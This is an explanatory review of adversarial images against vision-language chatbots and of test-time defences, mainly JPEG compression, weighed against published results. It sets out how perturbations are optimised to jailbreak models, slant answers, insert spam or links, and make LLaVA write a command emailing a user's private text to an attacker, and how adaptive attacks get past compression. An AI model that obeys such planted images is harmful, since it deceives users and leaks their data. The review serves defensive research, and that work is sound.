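# Test-time defences against adversarial images for multimodal chatbots: JPEG compression, anomaly detection and their limits

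## What is an adversarial image, and where can a chatbot's operator intervene?

An adversarial image is a picture that an attacker has altered to make a machine-learning model respond in a way the attacker chose. The change is often too faint for a person to see. Researchers have studied such pictures since about 2013, at first as a way to fool image classifiers, which sort each picture into one of a fixed set of categories. A chatbot that accepts images writes free text, so an attacker can aim for much more than a wrong label. An altered photo might get the chatbot to obey a request it would normally refuse, or to insert an advertisement into an otherwise sensible answer.

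A multimodal chatbot runs on a vision-language model (VLM), which takes an image and text as input and writes text. The operator can retrain the model to resist altered images, or leave it unchanged and put safeguards around it, such as compressing every incoming image. These safeguards are called test-time defences because they act while people use the model and don't alter its weights (the numbers it learned in training).

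### From pixels to an answer

LLaVA, an open VLM from 2023 that many attack experiments use, has a simple design, which *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes. Software crops a picture to a square, resizes it and cuts it into 576 patches. A vision encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, turns each patch into an embedding, a vector that represents what the patch shows. An adapter then converts each embedding into a vector of the size that the language model uses for words. In the first LLaVA, which Haotian Liu and colleagues described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), this adapter was a single matrix multiplication, or projection. The language model receives the 576 converted vectors together with the vectors for the user's words, and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

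In symbols, with *x* for the image, *p* for the user's text and *y* for the answer:

*y* = *D*( *T*(*p*) ⊕ *V*(*x*) )

Here *V* is the encoder with its projection, *T* turns the text into vectors, ⊕ joins the two sequences, and *D* is the language model.

Newer models keep these parts but change the proportions. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model family from Alibaba, describes an encoder followed by a small two-layer network that merges each 2×2 block of features into one visual token. An 896×896 picture becomes 784 visual tokens in that model, by the formula in *VTCBench* (2025). Google's Gemma 3 cuts a picture of the same size into 4,096 patches and averages them down to only 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Qwen3-VL also feeds the picture into the language model at several points, by adding features from three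 depths of the encoder to the language model's first three layers.

*A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that Qwen 2.5 VL puts the visual vectors in the language model's context, as it would the embedding of any other token. This matters most to an attacker because changing the pixels changes vectors that sit alongside the user's own words and can steer the model much as words do. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, treat an altered picture as a "soft prompt", a prompt made of vectors that need not correspond to any words. In their tests, LLaVA answered in Spanish 1% of the time when given a written instruction to do so, and 21% of the time when the instruction was hidden in the picture.

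Resizing matters because an attacker's changes to individual pixels must still work after it. The original Qwen-VL resized every picture to 448×448 pixels, while later versions let the number of tokens vary with the picture's size, as *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) recounts. Anthropic's developer guide for its Claude models, *Vision*, gives a patch size of 28×28 pixels and an upper limit on resolution, so recent models shrink a 3840×2160 picture to 2576×1449. Anthropic then pads the right and bottom edges to a multiple of 28. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses 32×32 patches and shrinks a 2048×2048 picture to 1600×1600 at the "high" detail setting, although the default setting leaves nearly every picture at its original size.

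### The attacker's problem

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image *x* and submits *x* + δ. A perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), limits the size of δ. Most experiments limit the change to each colour value separately, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Colour values run from 0 to 255, but researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1, so they express ε as a fraction of 255. With ε = 8/255, a red value of 120 can change to anything from 112 to 128 on the original scale.

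The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) lists other measures, including the L2 norm, which bounds the overall size of the change, and the L0 norm, which bounds how many elements change. Budgets under different norms can't be compared directly, and a budget doesn't guarantee that the change is invisible. For example, a common budget of 32/255 lets every colour value shift by about an eighth of its full range.

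Within the budget, the attacker looks for the perturbation that makes some target text as likely as possible:

minimise over δ: Σᵢ *L*( *D*(*T*(*p*ᵢ) ⊕ *V*(*x* + δ)), *y*ᵢ ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The loss *L* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the target text *y*ᵢ when it sees prompt *p*ᵢ, so a low loss means the model is likely to write the target. Summing the loss over many prompts makes the picture work for questions the attacker has never seen. In an untargeted attack, the attacker instead raises the loss on the correct answer and accepts whatever wrong answer results.

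The usual way to solve this is projected gradient descent (PGD), a method that *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) credits to Aleksander Madry and colleagues. Everything between the pixels and the output probabilities is differentiable, so calculus gives, for each colour value, the direction in which a small change lowers the loss. PGD moves every value one small step α in its helpful direction, clips any value that has strayed beyond the budget, and repeats:

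δ ← clip( δ − α · sign(∇*L*), −ε, ε )

The program also keeps every pixel within the valid brightness range. Zhang and colleagues ran 2,000 steps of 1/255 each, with a budget of 32/255. Making one image to attack MiniGPT-4, another open model from 2023, took about three and a half hours on a single graphics processor.

Chatbots also accept text, but images are easier to attack because they contain many pixels whose values vary almost continuously, whereas text is made of discrete units that can't be adjusted in small steps along a gradient. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) calculate that a 224×224 image, which fills 32 tokens in MiniGPT-4, can take about 10^362,507 different values, compared with at most 10^128 for 32 tokens of text drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary. Their text version of the same attack needed roughly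 12 times the computation and still reduced the loss less, though they caution that better text optimisers could narrow the gap.

An attacker can also skip the language model. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, compute gradients through the vision encoder alone and push the embedding of one picture towards that of another. The encoder holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four open models they attacked, so the attack needs little computation. It took about 100 seconds per picture on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where more than 20 minutes of optimisation through the whole model had failed. With a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, at least 93% of untargeted attacks succeeded on every model. Getting the model to describe a particular, randomly chosen other picture was much harder, and worked 41% of the time on Granite-Vision and 2%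 of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision.

### Attacker as user, attacker as stranger

In a jailbreak, the person typing is the attacker, who wants output the model's developer has trained it to withhold. Qi and colleagues took a photo of a panda and optimised it so that MiniGPT-4 (the 13-billion-parameter version) became more likely to write 66 derogatory sentences. With a budget of 16/255, the resulting image also raised the share of harmful answers to requests about violence and crime from 50.1% to 80.0%, although none of the 66 sentences was about how to commit a crime.

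A jailbreaker doesn't need to hide the attack from anyone, so the image can be pure coloured noise. Many defences assume that the perturbation is small, but here it need not be. The operator's defences are also limited because a jailbreaker can download an open model and run it without safeguards. Qi and colleagues make this point about filters on the model's output, and it applies equally to filters on incoming images.

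In an indirect injection, the attacker plants an altered picture on a web page or in a message, and the victim is a user who asks a chatbot about it. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Image Hijacks*, trained pictures that made LLaVA answer any question with one fixed sentence directing the user to a malicious website. The attack never worked when pixel changes were limited to 2/255, but it worked 94% of the time at 4/255 and 99% at 8/255.

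A fixed sentence is a weak deception because the attacker doesn't know what the victim will ask, and a person who asks about a chart and gets an unrelated advertisement will probably become suspicious. Zhang and colleagues therefore require an answer that responds properly to the question about the picture and also has a property the attacker chose. In their example, a user asks LLaVA about a chart of a stock's performance. The answer draws on the chart, but depending on the hidden instruction, it is optimistic or pessimistic, or includes spam or a link chosen by the attacker. They call such pictures self-interpreting images because each one carries instructions for its own interpretation.

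To make an adversarial image that slants a chatbot's answers, Zhang and colleagues first had ChatGPT write 100 questions about each picture and answer them with the desired slant, for instance "with a positive spin". They regenerated the set if an automatic evaluator found the slant in fewer than 80% of the answers. They then used 40% of the question-and-answer pairs to optimise the image with projected gradient descent (PGD) and kept the other 60% for testing. Because every training answer was a reasonable reply about the picture, the optimisation favoured replies that were both slanted and relevant.

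They tried twelve such aims on 15 pictures and three open models: MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. With a perturbation budget of 32/255, the spam message appeared in 51%, 33% and 49% of answers respectively, and never in answers about the unaltered pictures. ChatGPT, used as the judge, rated about 96% of the answers relevant to the question and the picture. It rated none of the answers relevant for jailbreak pictures with the same budget. Evidently, a small perturbation alone doesn't keep the answers sensible, and the choice of training text matters a good deal.

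In an attack on human readers, the model's answers must fit the picture. This matters less when the model can act, because software may execute a command before anyone reads the out-of-place answer. Bailey and colleagues also trained pictures that made LLaVA write a command to email the user's private text to the attacker, and at 32/255 this succeeded in 96% of tests.

### What the attacker knows

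PGD needs gradients, which can't be computed without the model's weights. An attacker who has the weights has white-box access, as anyone does with an openly released model. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, as customers of a commercial chatbot normally do. Jain and colleagues describe an intermediate case, gray-box access, in which the attacker knows some component but not the rest. Gray-box access may be common because developers reuse public vision encoders, and the method of Zini and colleagues requires only the encoder.

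An attacker without access to a closed model's gradients can try a transfer attack, optimising a picture on an open model in the hope that it also works on the closed one. Bailey and colleagues found that their fixed-sentence pictures never transferred between LLaVA and another open model, BLIP-2. Even a picture trained on two models together, with success rates of 99.8% and 80.6% on those two, failed every time on BLIP-2. Attacks with looser goals transferred better. Pictures that Qi and colleagues made on MiniGPT-4 raised InstructBLIP's share of toxic outputs from 34.2% to 57.5%.

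Zhang and colleagues likewise raised LLaVA's rate of positive answers from 13% to 47% with images made on MiniGPT-4, after picking the best of ten saved versions of each. The same approach failed on OpenAI's GPT-4o, where positive answers fell from 28% to 23%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that unknown preprocessing or a different encoder may explain this. Making a model reproduce an exact sentence is a much stricter test than changing the tone of its answer, which probably explains some of the disagreement between these studies.

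In a non-adaptive attack, the attacker optimises the image against the model alone, as if no defence existed. In an adaptive attack, the attacker accounts for the defence, for example by passing each candidate image through the operator's compressor during optimisation. An attacker who has all the model's weights can still mount a non-adaptive attack, so the phrase "white-box attack" in a paper doesn't by itself mean that the defence was tested against an adaptive one.

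### Where the operator can step in

Before the picture reaches the encoder, the operator can transform it with JPEG compression or a little random noise, hoping to disrupt the attacker's perturbation while leaving the visible content intact. Resizing already has a similar effect, though that is not its purpose. The operator can also purify the picture at this stage with a generative model, usually a diffusion model, which has learned to turn noise into realistic pictures. Software adds noise to the incoming picture, and the diffusion model then reconstructs a clean-looking version, ideally without the perturbation.

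A detector labels the picture clean or adversarial without trying to repair it, and the operator decides whether to refuse the picture or pass it to a person. The evidence can come from the picture, from its embedding or from activity deeper in the language model. Zhang and colleagues compare the embedding of a picture with the embeddings of slightly altered copies, on the theory that a real photo's embedding should barely change. The last place to intervene is the answer, which the operator can screen for harmful content or compare with the answers that altered copies of the picture produce.

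Not every operator can use all of these. A company that runs its own model can read embeddings and internal activity, but one that builds a product on another firm's service can usually work only with the incoming image and the outgoing text.

Adversarial training instead changes the model's weights. In the method Madry and colleagues describe in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the developer searches for the most damaging perturbation of each training image and trains the network on the perturbed version. Qi and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding at the scale of modern language models, and point out that most such defences assume a fixed list of classes, whereas a chatbot produces free text.

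### Measuring attacks and defences

Suppose an operator has eight stock charts, four clean and four adversarial, and the attacker wants optimistic answers. The model answers optimistically about three of the four adversarial charts, so the attack success rate is 75%. It also answers optimistically about one of the clean charts, perhaps because that stock had a good year, so the clean baseline is 25%. If compressing the images lowers the attack success rate from 75% to 25%, the compression has worked as well as it could, even though a quarter of the answers are still optimistic.

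Suppose a detector gives the clean charts suspicion scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and the adversarial ones 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the operator rejects everything above 0.35, the detector catches all four adversarial charts but also rejects one of the four clean ones, a false positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false positive but misses half of the attacks. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the detector without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one. Here the adversarial chart scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A detector with a good AUROC can therefore still have a false positive rate too high for any operator to accept.

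An attack success rate means little without a baseline showing how often the model gives the same kind of answer to clean images, and this baseline varies widely with the attacker's aim. On clean pictures, Zhang and colleagues found that 18% of MiniGPT-4's answers were positive, 16% negative and 66% neutral. (One of their tables prints 8% for positive, but only 18% makes the shares add up to 100%.) At 32/255 the attack raised positive answers to 44%, a gain of 26 percentage points, while its 70% success rate for neutral answers was a gain of only four points. Jailbreak success rates need a baseline too. In the panda experiment, MiniGPT-4 already complied with 50.1% of the requests about violence and crime when it saw an ordinary photo.

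Some papers omit the baseline. Zini and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the descriptions of an altered picture and the original differed, but they don't report how often it judges two descriptions of the same unaltered picture to be different. Most of their 93% is surely due to the attack, but without that baseline we don't know how low a defence could push the figure.

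## How does JPEG compression disrupt a perturbation?

JPEG makes image files smaller by discarding detail that people barely notice. Adversarial perturbations are usually hard to notice too, so JPEG might also discard them. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2017) gives this reason for trying JPEG as a defence. An operator using this defence compresses each incoming image, decompresses it and gives the model the result.

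### From pixels to coefficients and back

The encoder first converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value and two colour values. People see fine detail in brightness better than in colour, so the encoder usually keeps brightness at full resolution but stores only one pair of colour values for each 2×2 square of pixels. The Independent JPEG Group's compression software uses this subsampling by default (Lane, 1998, *jcparam.c*).

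Subsampling alone can remove part of a perturbation. Suppose an attack raises a pixel's red and blue by 8 and lowers its green by 8. The pixel's brightness changes by only about 1.4, while its two colour values change by about 5 and 7. If the attack shifts neighbouring pixels' colours the opposite way, averaging over the 2×2 square cancels much of the colour change.

Next, the encoder cuts the brightness and colour layers into blocks of 8×8 values, subtracts 128 from each value to centre them on zero, and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT). This rewrites the 64 values of a block as a mixture of 64 fixed wave patterns, which range from a uniform patch to something close to a fine checkerboard. Each of the 64 resulting coefficients gives the amount of one pattern. The JPEG standard, CCITT's *Rec. T.81* (1992), gives the formula:

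*S*(*u*,*v*) = ¼ *C*(*u*) *C*(*v*) Σₓ Σᵧ *s*(*x*,*y*) cos[(2*x*+1)*u*π/16] cos[(2*y*+1)*v*π/16]

Here *s*(*x*,*y*) is the value in column *x* and row *y*, and *u* and *v* are the horizontal and vertical frequencies, each from 0 to 7. The factor *C* is 1/√2 at frequency 0 and 1 at every other frequency. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across the block, and high frequencies describe changes from one pixel to the next.

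The DCT loses nothing, since a decoder can reverse it. The loss comes when the encoder divides each coefficient by a step size *q*, taken from a quantisation table, and rounds to the nearest whole number *k*. The decoder can only multiply back:

*k* = round( *S* / *q* ),  *R* = *k* × *q*

The recovered coefficient *R* is therefore always a multiple of *q*, and any coefficient smaller than half a step becomes zero. The encoder packs the whole numbers into a file without further loss. To rebuild the picture, the decoder reverses the DCT, adds 128, limits the values to between 0 and 255 and converts them back to red, green and blue. Colour subsampling and the rounding of coefficients account for nearly all the information JPEG discards.

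The standard doesn't prescribe a quantisation table, but it offers an example based on experiments with human vision. Lane's code adopts the example and scales it by a percentage that depends on the quality factor, Q:

scale = 5000 / Q for Q below 50, and 200 − 2Q for Q of 50 or more

At Q=50, the encoder uses the quantisation table unchanged. At Q=75, the quantisation steps are half as large, and at Q=100 every step is 1, the smallest the software allows.

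### A worked example

In the standard brightness table, the highest-frequency coefficient has a step of 99, and one of the lowest-frequency coefficients has a step of 11. After scaling and rounding, these steps become 50 and 6 at Q=75, and 20 and 2 at Q=90. The table below gives the decoded values when a perturbation contributes 8 or 32 to one of these coefficients.

| Quality | Steps (high, low) | 8 at high frequency | 8 at low frequency | 32 at high frequency | 32 at low frequency |
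|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q=50 | 99, 11 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 33 |
| Q=75 | 50, 6 | 0 | 6 | 50 | 30 |
| Q=90 | 20, 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 32 |

The coefficient of 8 rounds to zero at high frequency at all three settings, but largely survives at low frequency. The coefficient of 32 rounds to zero only at high frequency and Q=50. At the other two settings, it rounds up to a whole step and so becomes larger.

These two sizes correspond to common perturbation budgets. The DCT preserves the sum of the squared values in a block, so if an attack uses its whole budget of 8/255 to shift every pixel's brightness up or down by 8 levels, its coefficients have a root-mean-square size of 8. With a budget of 32/255, the same kind of attack has coefficients with a root-mean-square size of 32. An attacker can also concentrate the change in a few coefficients and make those much larger.

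The encoder rounds the sum of picture and perturbation, although the example treats the perturbation as if it were compressed separately. Suppose the photo's own high-frequency coefficient is 45 and the step is 99. Without the perturbation, the coefficient rounds to 0. A perturbation of 8 raises it to 53, which rounds to 99, so compression enlarges the attacker's change from 8 to 99. At low frequency, with a step of 11, the same perturbation can disappear. If it raises a coefficient from 17 to 25, both values round to 22.

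JPEG still removes most high-frequency perturbation in practice because the photo's own high-frequency coefficients are usually close to zero, except in finely textured areas such as foliage. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) describes a tool that perturbs personal photos to keep people from making deepfakes with them. It reports that, at Q=50, coefficients kept about 80–90% of their size at the lowest frequencies and 15–20% at the highest. The tool therefore puts its perturbations at low and middle frequencies.

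### The first tests on image classifiers

In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) tested compression at Q=75 on OverFeat, a convolutional neural network (CNN) that sorts photos into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard test collection. A CNN analyses a picture by passing small filters over it. They attacked the images with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient once and shifts every colour value by the full budget in the direction that increases the model's error.

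OverFeat classified 58% of the unaltered photos correctly. With a budget of 1/255, the attack cut this to 23%, and JPEG compression raised it to 48%. In one case, the attack made OverFeat label a photo of an agama, a kind of lizard, as a "rock crab" with 93% confidence. After compression, OverFeat labelled it an agama again, with 96% confidence. Compression helped much less against larger perturbations, raising accuracy from 11% to 26% at 5/255 and from 9% to 17% at 10/255.

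This fits the arithmetic above. The smallest brightness step at Q=75 is 5, so a perturbation coefficient of about 1 rounds to zero at every frequency if the photo's own coefficient is near zero. A perturbation coefficient of 10 survives at many low frequencies.

Dziugaite and colleagues proposed a more general explanation. Natural photos make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, and a classifier learns to behave sensibly only within that part. An adversarial perturbation pushes a photo out of it. Because nearly all of ImageNet's photos were JPEG files, compressing an altered photo might push it back towards the kind of image the classifier was trained on. Das and colleagues proposed the same hypothesis a year later.

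The hypothesis that compression returns photos to the natural range is only partly convincing. If it did, a compressed adversarial photo should do as well as a compressed clean one, but on average it did somewhat worse, even at a perturbation size of 1/255. Any adversarial image can also be saved as a JPEG, so being a JPEG image can't be enough to make it harmless. Dziugaite and colleagues concluded that they did not yet understand why compression reverses small perturbations.

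They ruled out the possibility that any disturbance of the right size would counter the perturbation. They took the changes that JPEG made to each adversarial photo, shuffled them among the pixels and added them back to the uncompressed adversarial photo. At 1/255, accuracy fell to 7%, from 23% with no defence.

*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) later examined pictures altered to spoil a model trained on them. Before compression, the pixel changes clustered around two values. After compression at Q=25, the differences between the altered and clean pictures followed a bell curve, like random error. This doesn't show that JPEG works by turning a careful pattern into noise, because random-looking error made matters worse in the shuffling test. Some of the bell curve may also be JPEG's ordinary damage to the photo.

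### How much compression, and which part of it?

Das and colleagues varied the JPEG quality from 100 down to 20. They used two small CNNs, one for CIFAR-10 (32×32 pictures in ten categories) and one for a set of German traffic signs. Besides FGSM, they tested DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier put a picture in a different category. Stronger compression generally helped up to a point, after which errors rose again, probably because JPEG's own blocky distortions began to cause misclassifications.

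They got their best results by retraining the classifier on pictures compressed at nine quality settings and having the nine resulting networks vote on nine compressed versions of each picture. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 29% to 80% under FGSM with a budget of 0.02 (about 5/255), and from 27% to 83% under DeepFool. Because they retrained the classifier, an operator can't use these figures to predict what compression would do for an unchanged model.

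*SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) reported a much larger test, which attacked ResNet-v2 50, a larger CNN, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photos. It added I-FGSM, which repeats FGSM in small steps and is close to PGD. The full defence, also called SHIELD, compresses each 8×8 block at a quality chosen at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80, and takes a vote among four retrained networks. The table gives the percentage of photos classified correctly, with a budget of 4/255 for the last two attacks.

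| Defence | No attack | DeepFool | I-FGSM | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 10 | 7 | 18 |
| JPEG, Q=100 | 75 | 74 | 53 | 44 |
| JPEG, Q=80 | 74 | 74 | 58 | 47 |
| JPEG, Q=50 | 72 | 72 | 61 | 51 |
| JPEG, Q=20 | 68 | 67 | 62 | 56 |
| SHIELD | 72 | 72 | 66 | 59 |

*SHIELD* reports in its abstract that its approach eliminates up to 98% of attacks by an attacker who has the model's weights. That number is the share of lost accuracy that plain JPEG recovered against DeepFool, at the mildest compression in the paper's table. DeepFool stops as soon as a photo crosses the model's decision boundary, so almost any disturbance can push the photo back. Even rounding pixels to whole numbers, which the encoder requires, may undo some of DeepFool's changes. An attacker who doesn't need the smallest possible perturbation can push the photo further past the boundary.

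The result at Q=100 is odd if JPEG works mainly by removing high frequencies. Every quantisation step is 1 at that setting, so rounding changes a coefficient by at most half a unit and should leave a 4/255 perturbation of brightness almost intact. Yet Q=100 gave about four-fifths of the best improvement from any JPEG setting against I-FGSM, and about two-thirds against FGSM. Colour subsampling is the most likely reason, since it happens at every quality setting. Das and colleagues suggested this in 2017 after seeing DeepFool's success drop sharply at Q=100, but they didn't test it by switching subsampling off.

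Das and colleagues favour the high-frequency explanation in *SHIELD*, arguing that attacks are not designed to preserve a photo's usual balance of frequencies. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) partly supports this. It reports that perturbations against an ordinarily trained classifier spread evenly over all frequencies, whereas natural photos are concentrated at low frequencies. But much of an evenly spread perturbation is still at low frequencies, where JPEG's quantisation steps are small, so the paper concludes that JPEG should not be expected to stop worst-case perturbations. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) goes further, arguing that adversarial examples are neither a high-frequency nor a low-frequency phenomenon and citing earlier attacks that succeeded using only low frequencies.

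All these tests of plain JPEG were non-adaptive. *SHIELD* uses "gray-box" for an attacker who has every weight but doesn't know about the defence. Das and colleagues also considered JPEG's rounding an obstacle to attackers because it has no useful gradient. However, an attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation.

### Other compressors

JPEG2000, a later standard, replaces the DCT with wavelets and doesn't need to cut the picture into blocks, so it avoids JPEG's visible block edges. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel, 2018) compared the two on 1,000 ImageNet photos and Inception v3, another CNN. Under a repeated-step attack at 15/255, accuracy without a defence was 1.6%. At the strongest available compression, JPEG2000 raised it to 51% and JPEG raised it to 23%.

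But JPEG2000 had shrunk the files to about 5 KB, while JPEG had shrunk them only to between 9 and 11.5 KB. When Aydemir and colleagues matched the two for overall distortion instead, JPEG2000 did better in nine of sixteen comparisons, JPEG did better in six, and one was a tie. The amount of compression seems to matter more here than the format.

Learned compressors replace the fixed DCT with neural networks, one that turns the picture into a compact code and another that rebuilds the picture from it. Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025) tested two of these compressors, ELIC and HiFiC, in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*. ELIC aims for a small file and a close match to the original, while HiFiC's developers also trained it to produce realistic-looking pictures. The tests used two image classifiers, ResNet50, which is a CNN, and ViT-B/16, which is a vision transformer. A vision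 transformer cuts a picture into patches and relates them to one another. The chatbot LLaVA also uses one as its vision encoder, so ViT-B/16 is more similar to a chatbot than ResNet50 is.

The table shows accuracy on Imagenette, an easy ten-category subset of ImageNet, under a non-adaptive I-FGSM attack at 8/255. Both classifiers scored above 99% on unaltered photos. Bits per pixel measures the size of the compressed file.

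| Defence | Bits per pixel | ResNet50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| JPEG, Q=75 | 1.65 | 82.4% | 3.0% |
| JPEG, Q=25 | 0.78 | 98.5% | 56.1% |
| JPEG, Q=10 | 0.48 | 97.9% | 92.5% |
| HiFiC, lowest quality | 0.15 | 96.2% | 98.4% |
| ELIC, third-lowest quality | 0.14 | 98.1% | 96.8% |

JPEG at Q=75, the default in Lane's code, restored most of the CNN's accuracy but almost none of the transformer's. Very mild compression also helped less than in *SHIELD*. At Q=95 and a budget of 4/255, ResNet50 reached only 34% accuracy, up from 6.5% without a defence. The two tests used different networks, attack settings and JPEG software, so the reason for the gap isn't clear, but an operator shouldn't count on the large gains *SHIELD* reported at Q=100 in 2018.

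Räber and colleagues conclude that learned compression is the better defence, especially for the transformer. Their main comparison is between JPEG at Q=25 and learned compressors that keep less than a fifth as much data. With JPEG at Q=10, most of the gap closes, and the transformer still classifies 99.2% of unaltered photos correctly. But these photos come from ten easy categories, which tolerate heavy compression well. On 1,000 photos from the full ImageNet, every defence reduced accuracy on unaltered photos more, and a compressor that preserves what matters in a small file has a larger advantage there.

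A few months later, much the same group (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) criticised the earlier evaluation in *Keep It Real* and argued that realism, more than compression itself, makes these defences hard to attack. Realism here means how closely the rebuilt pictures, taken together, resemble natural ones. When a realistic compressor loses the exact texture of some leaves, it invents plausible leaf texture, whereas JPEG leaves blocks and smears. The classifier then sees a natural-looking picture in which the new detail covers the attacker's changes. This revives the 2016 idea of returning a picture to the natural range, but uses a network that has learned what natural pictures look like. They support their argument with adaptive attacks.

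## Does JPEG compression stop adversarial images aimed at chatbots?

JPEG compression's effectiveness against attacks on vision-language models ranges from complete to almost none. It reduced the success rate of one attack on MiniGPT-4 to roughly the rate at which ordinary pictures produce the same answers. An attack on Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model, still succeeded 94.2% of the time after compression, down from 98.7%. Neither attack was adapted to withstand compression, so adaptation can't explain the gap.

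### Slanted answers and the clean baseline

Zhang and colleagues applied JPEG compression to pictures they had made to slant MiniGPT-4's answers, with a perturbation budget of 32/255. They don't state the quality setting. Without a defence, pictures meant to produce positive answers did so 44% of the time, and compression lowered this to 23%. The clean baseline was 18%, so compression removed 21 of the 26 percentage points that the attack had added.

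Pictures designed to produce neutral answers succeeded 70% of the time before compression and 63% after it. This small drop doesn't show that compression failed, because unaltered pictures get neutral answers 66% of the time. For pictures designed to produce negative answers, the success rate fell from 33% to 10%, compared with 16% for unaltered pictures.

A simple way to compare such results is to ask what share of the attack's effect the defence removed:

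share removed = (before − after) / (before − clean)

For positive answers this is 21/26, or 81%. A useless defence scores zero, and one that restores the clean baseline scores 100%. The measure is unreliable when the attack has little effect, as with the four-point gain for neutral answers.

Negative answers may have fallen below the clean baseline by chance, since Zhang and colleagues used only 15 pictures. Compression might also make MiniGPT-4's answers less negative in general. To find out, they would have needed to compress the clean pictures too. Those compressed pictures are, strictly speaking, the right baseline for a defended model. The later JPEG tests on jailbreaks and captions also omit this baseline.

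Zhang and colleagues tested JPEG on only three of their twelve attack aims, all of them about sentiment. The spam attack would have made a clearer test, because the spam rate on unaltered images is zero.

### Jailbreaks

*Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested mild compression against two jailbreaks on InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5. Each attack had a perturbation budget of 32/255 and produced one picture that the attacker can submit with any harmful request.

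The older attack, toxic continuation, follows Qi and colleagues' panda experiment and uses the same 66 derogatory sentences. The program gives the model the opening of a sentence and adjusts the picture to make the next word more likely. Kim and colleagues object that the toxic opening itself causes much of the harmful output. Even with an ordinary picture, the two models produced harmful continuations of the most toxic openings about 20% of the time.

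The benign-to-toxic attack optimises an image to make the model follow a harmless opening, such as "Humans need", with a toxic word, such as "stupid". Because the opening is harmless, the toxicity has to come from the image. The attack used these pairs in 10% of the optimisation steps for InstructBLIP and 20% for LLaVA-1.5, and toxic continuation in the rest.

The researchers then sent the models the harmful instructions from the AdvBench test collection and had Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judge the answers. InstructBLIP gave unsafe answers 62.1% of the time even with an ordinary picture. The older attack raised this rate to 77.9%. Compression lowered it to 75.3% at Q=95 and to 60.8% at Q=90, slightly below the rate with an ordinary picture. The new attack raised the rate to 83.6%, and compression lowered it to 82.9% at Q=95 and 65.6% at Q=90.

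LLaVA-1.5 is harder to jailbreak and gives unsafe answers 16.9% of the time when the picture is ordinary. The older attack raised that rate to only 25.5%, and even compression at Q=95 cancelled the increase. The new attack raised it to 58.6%, and compression at Q=90 lowered it only to 34.8%, about twice the rate for ordinary pictures.

Kim and colleagues conclude that compression nearly neutralises the older attack while the new one stays robust. Their LLaVA-1.5 results mostly support this, but their InstructBLIP results mostly contradict it. On LLaVA-1.5, compression at Q=90 brought the older attack within two points of the clean rate on all five test collections, while the new one stayed at least ten points above it on four. On the fifth, RealToxicityPrompts, compression removed 89% of the new attack's effect. On InstructBLIP, the same compression removed 84% of the new attack's effect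 on AdvBench. On StrongREJECT, it lowered the older attack's rate only from 83.0% to 82.8%, against a clean rate of 75.2%. On three of the five collections, compression removed a smaller share of the older attack's effect on InstructBLIP than of the new one's.

The measured success rate also depends on the judge. Kim and colleagues scored the same answers with Detoxify, a classifier that detects abusive language. By that measure, the new attack's success rate on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 12.7% to zero at Q=90. Compression evidently stopped the abusive language, but the model still complied with many of the harmful requests.

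In one case, compression helped the attacker, according to Detoxify's scores. The older attack on InstructBLIP produced abusive answers to 7.8% of the AdvBench instructions without compression, 17.9% at Q=95 and 1.7% at Q=90. The rate also rose at Q=95 on the other four collections, though only slightly on one. Kim and colleagues don't explain the rise, but an operator who chooses very mild compression to protect picture quality could leave the chatbot more vulnerable than with no compression.

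### Ruined captions

The attack that compression barely affected has a different purpose. It uses a perturbation called VEV-UAP, which Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) describe in *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, a paper since revised to include newer models. The perturbation is universal, meaning the attacker computes it once and can add it to any picture.

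VEV-UAP disturbs a vision encoder's value vectors, which carry information between patches of the image at each layer. Kim and colleagues found that disturbing these vectors in the encoder's middle layers affected the language model most. They optimised one perturbation, with a budget of 16/255, to push those vectors as far as possible from their usual direction across 200,000 ImageNet photos. The optimisation uses no text and no language model.

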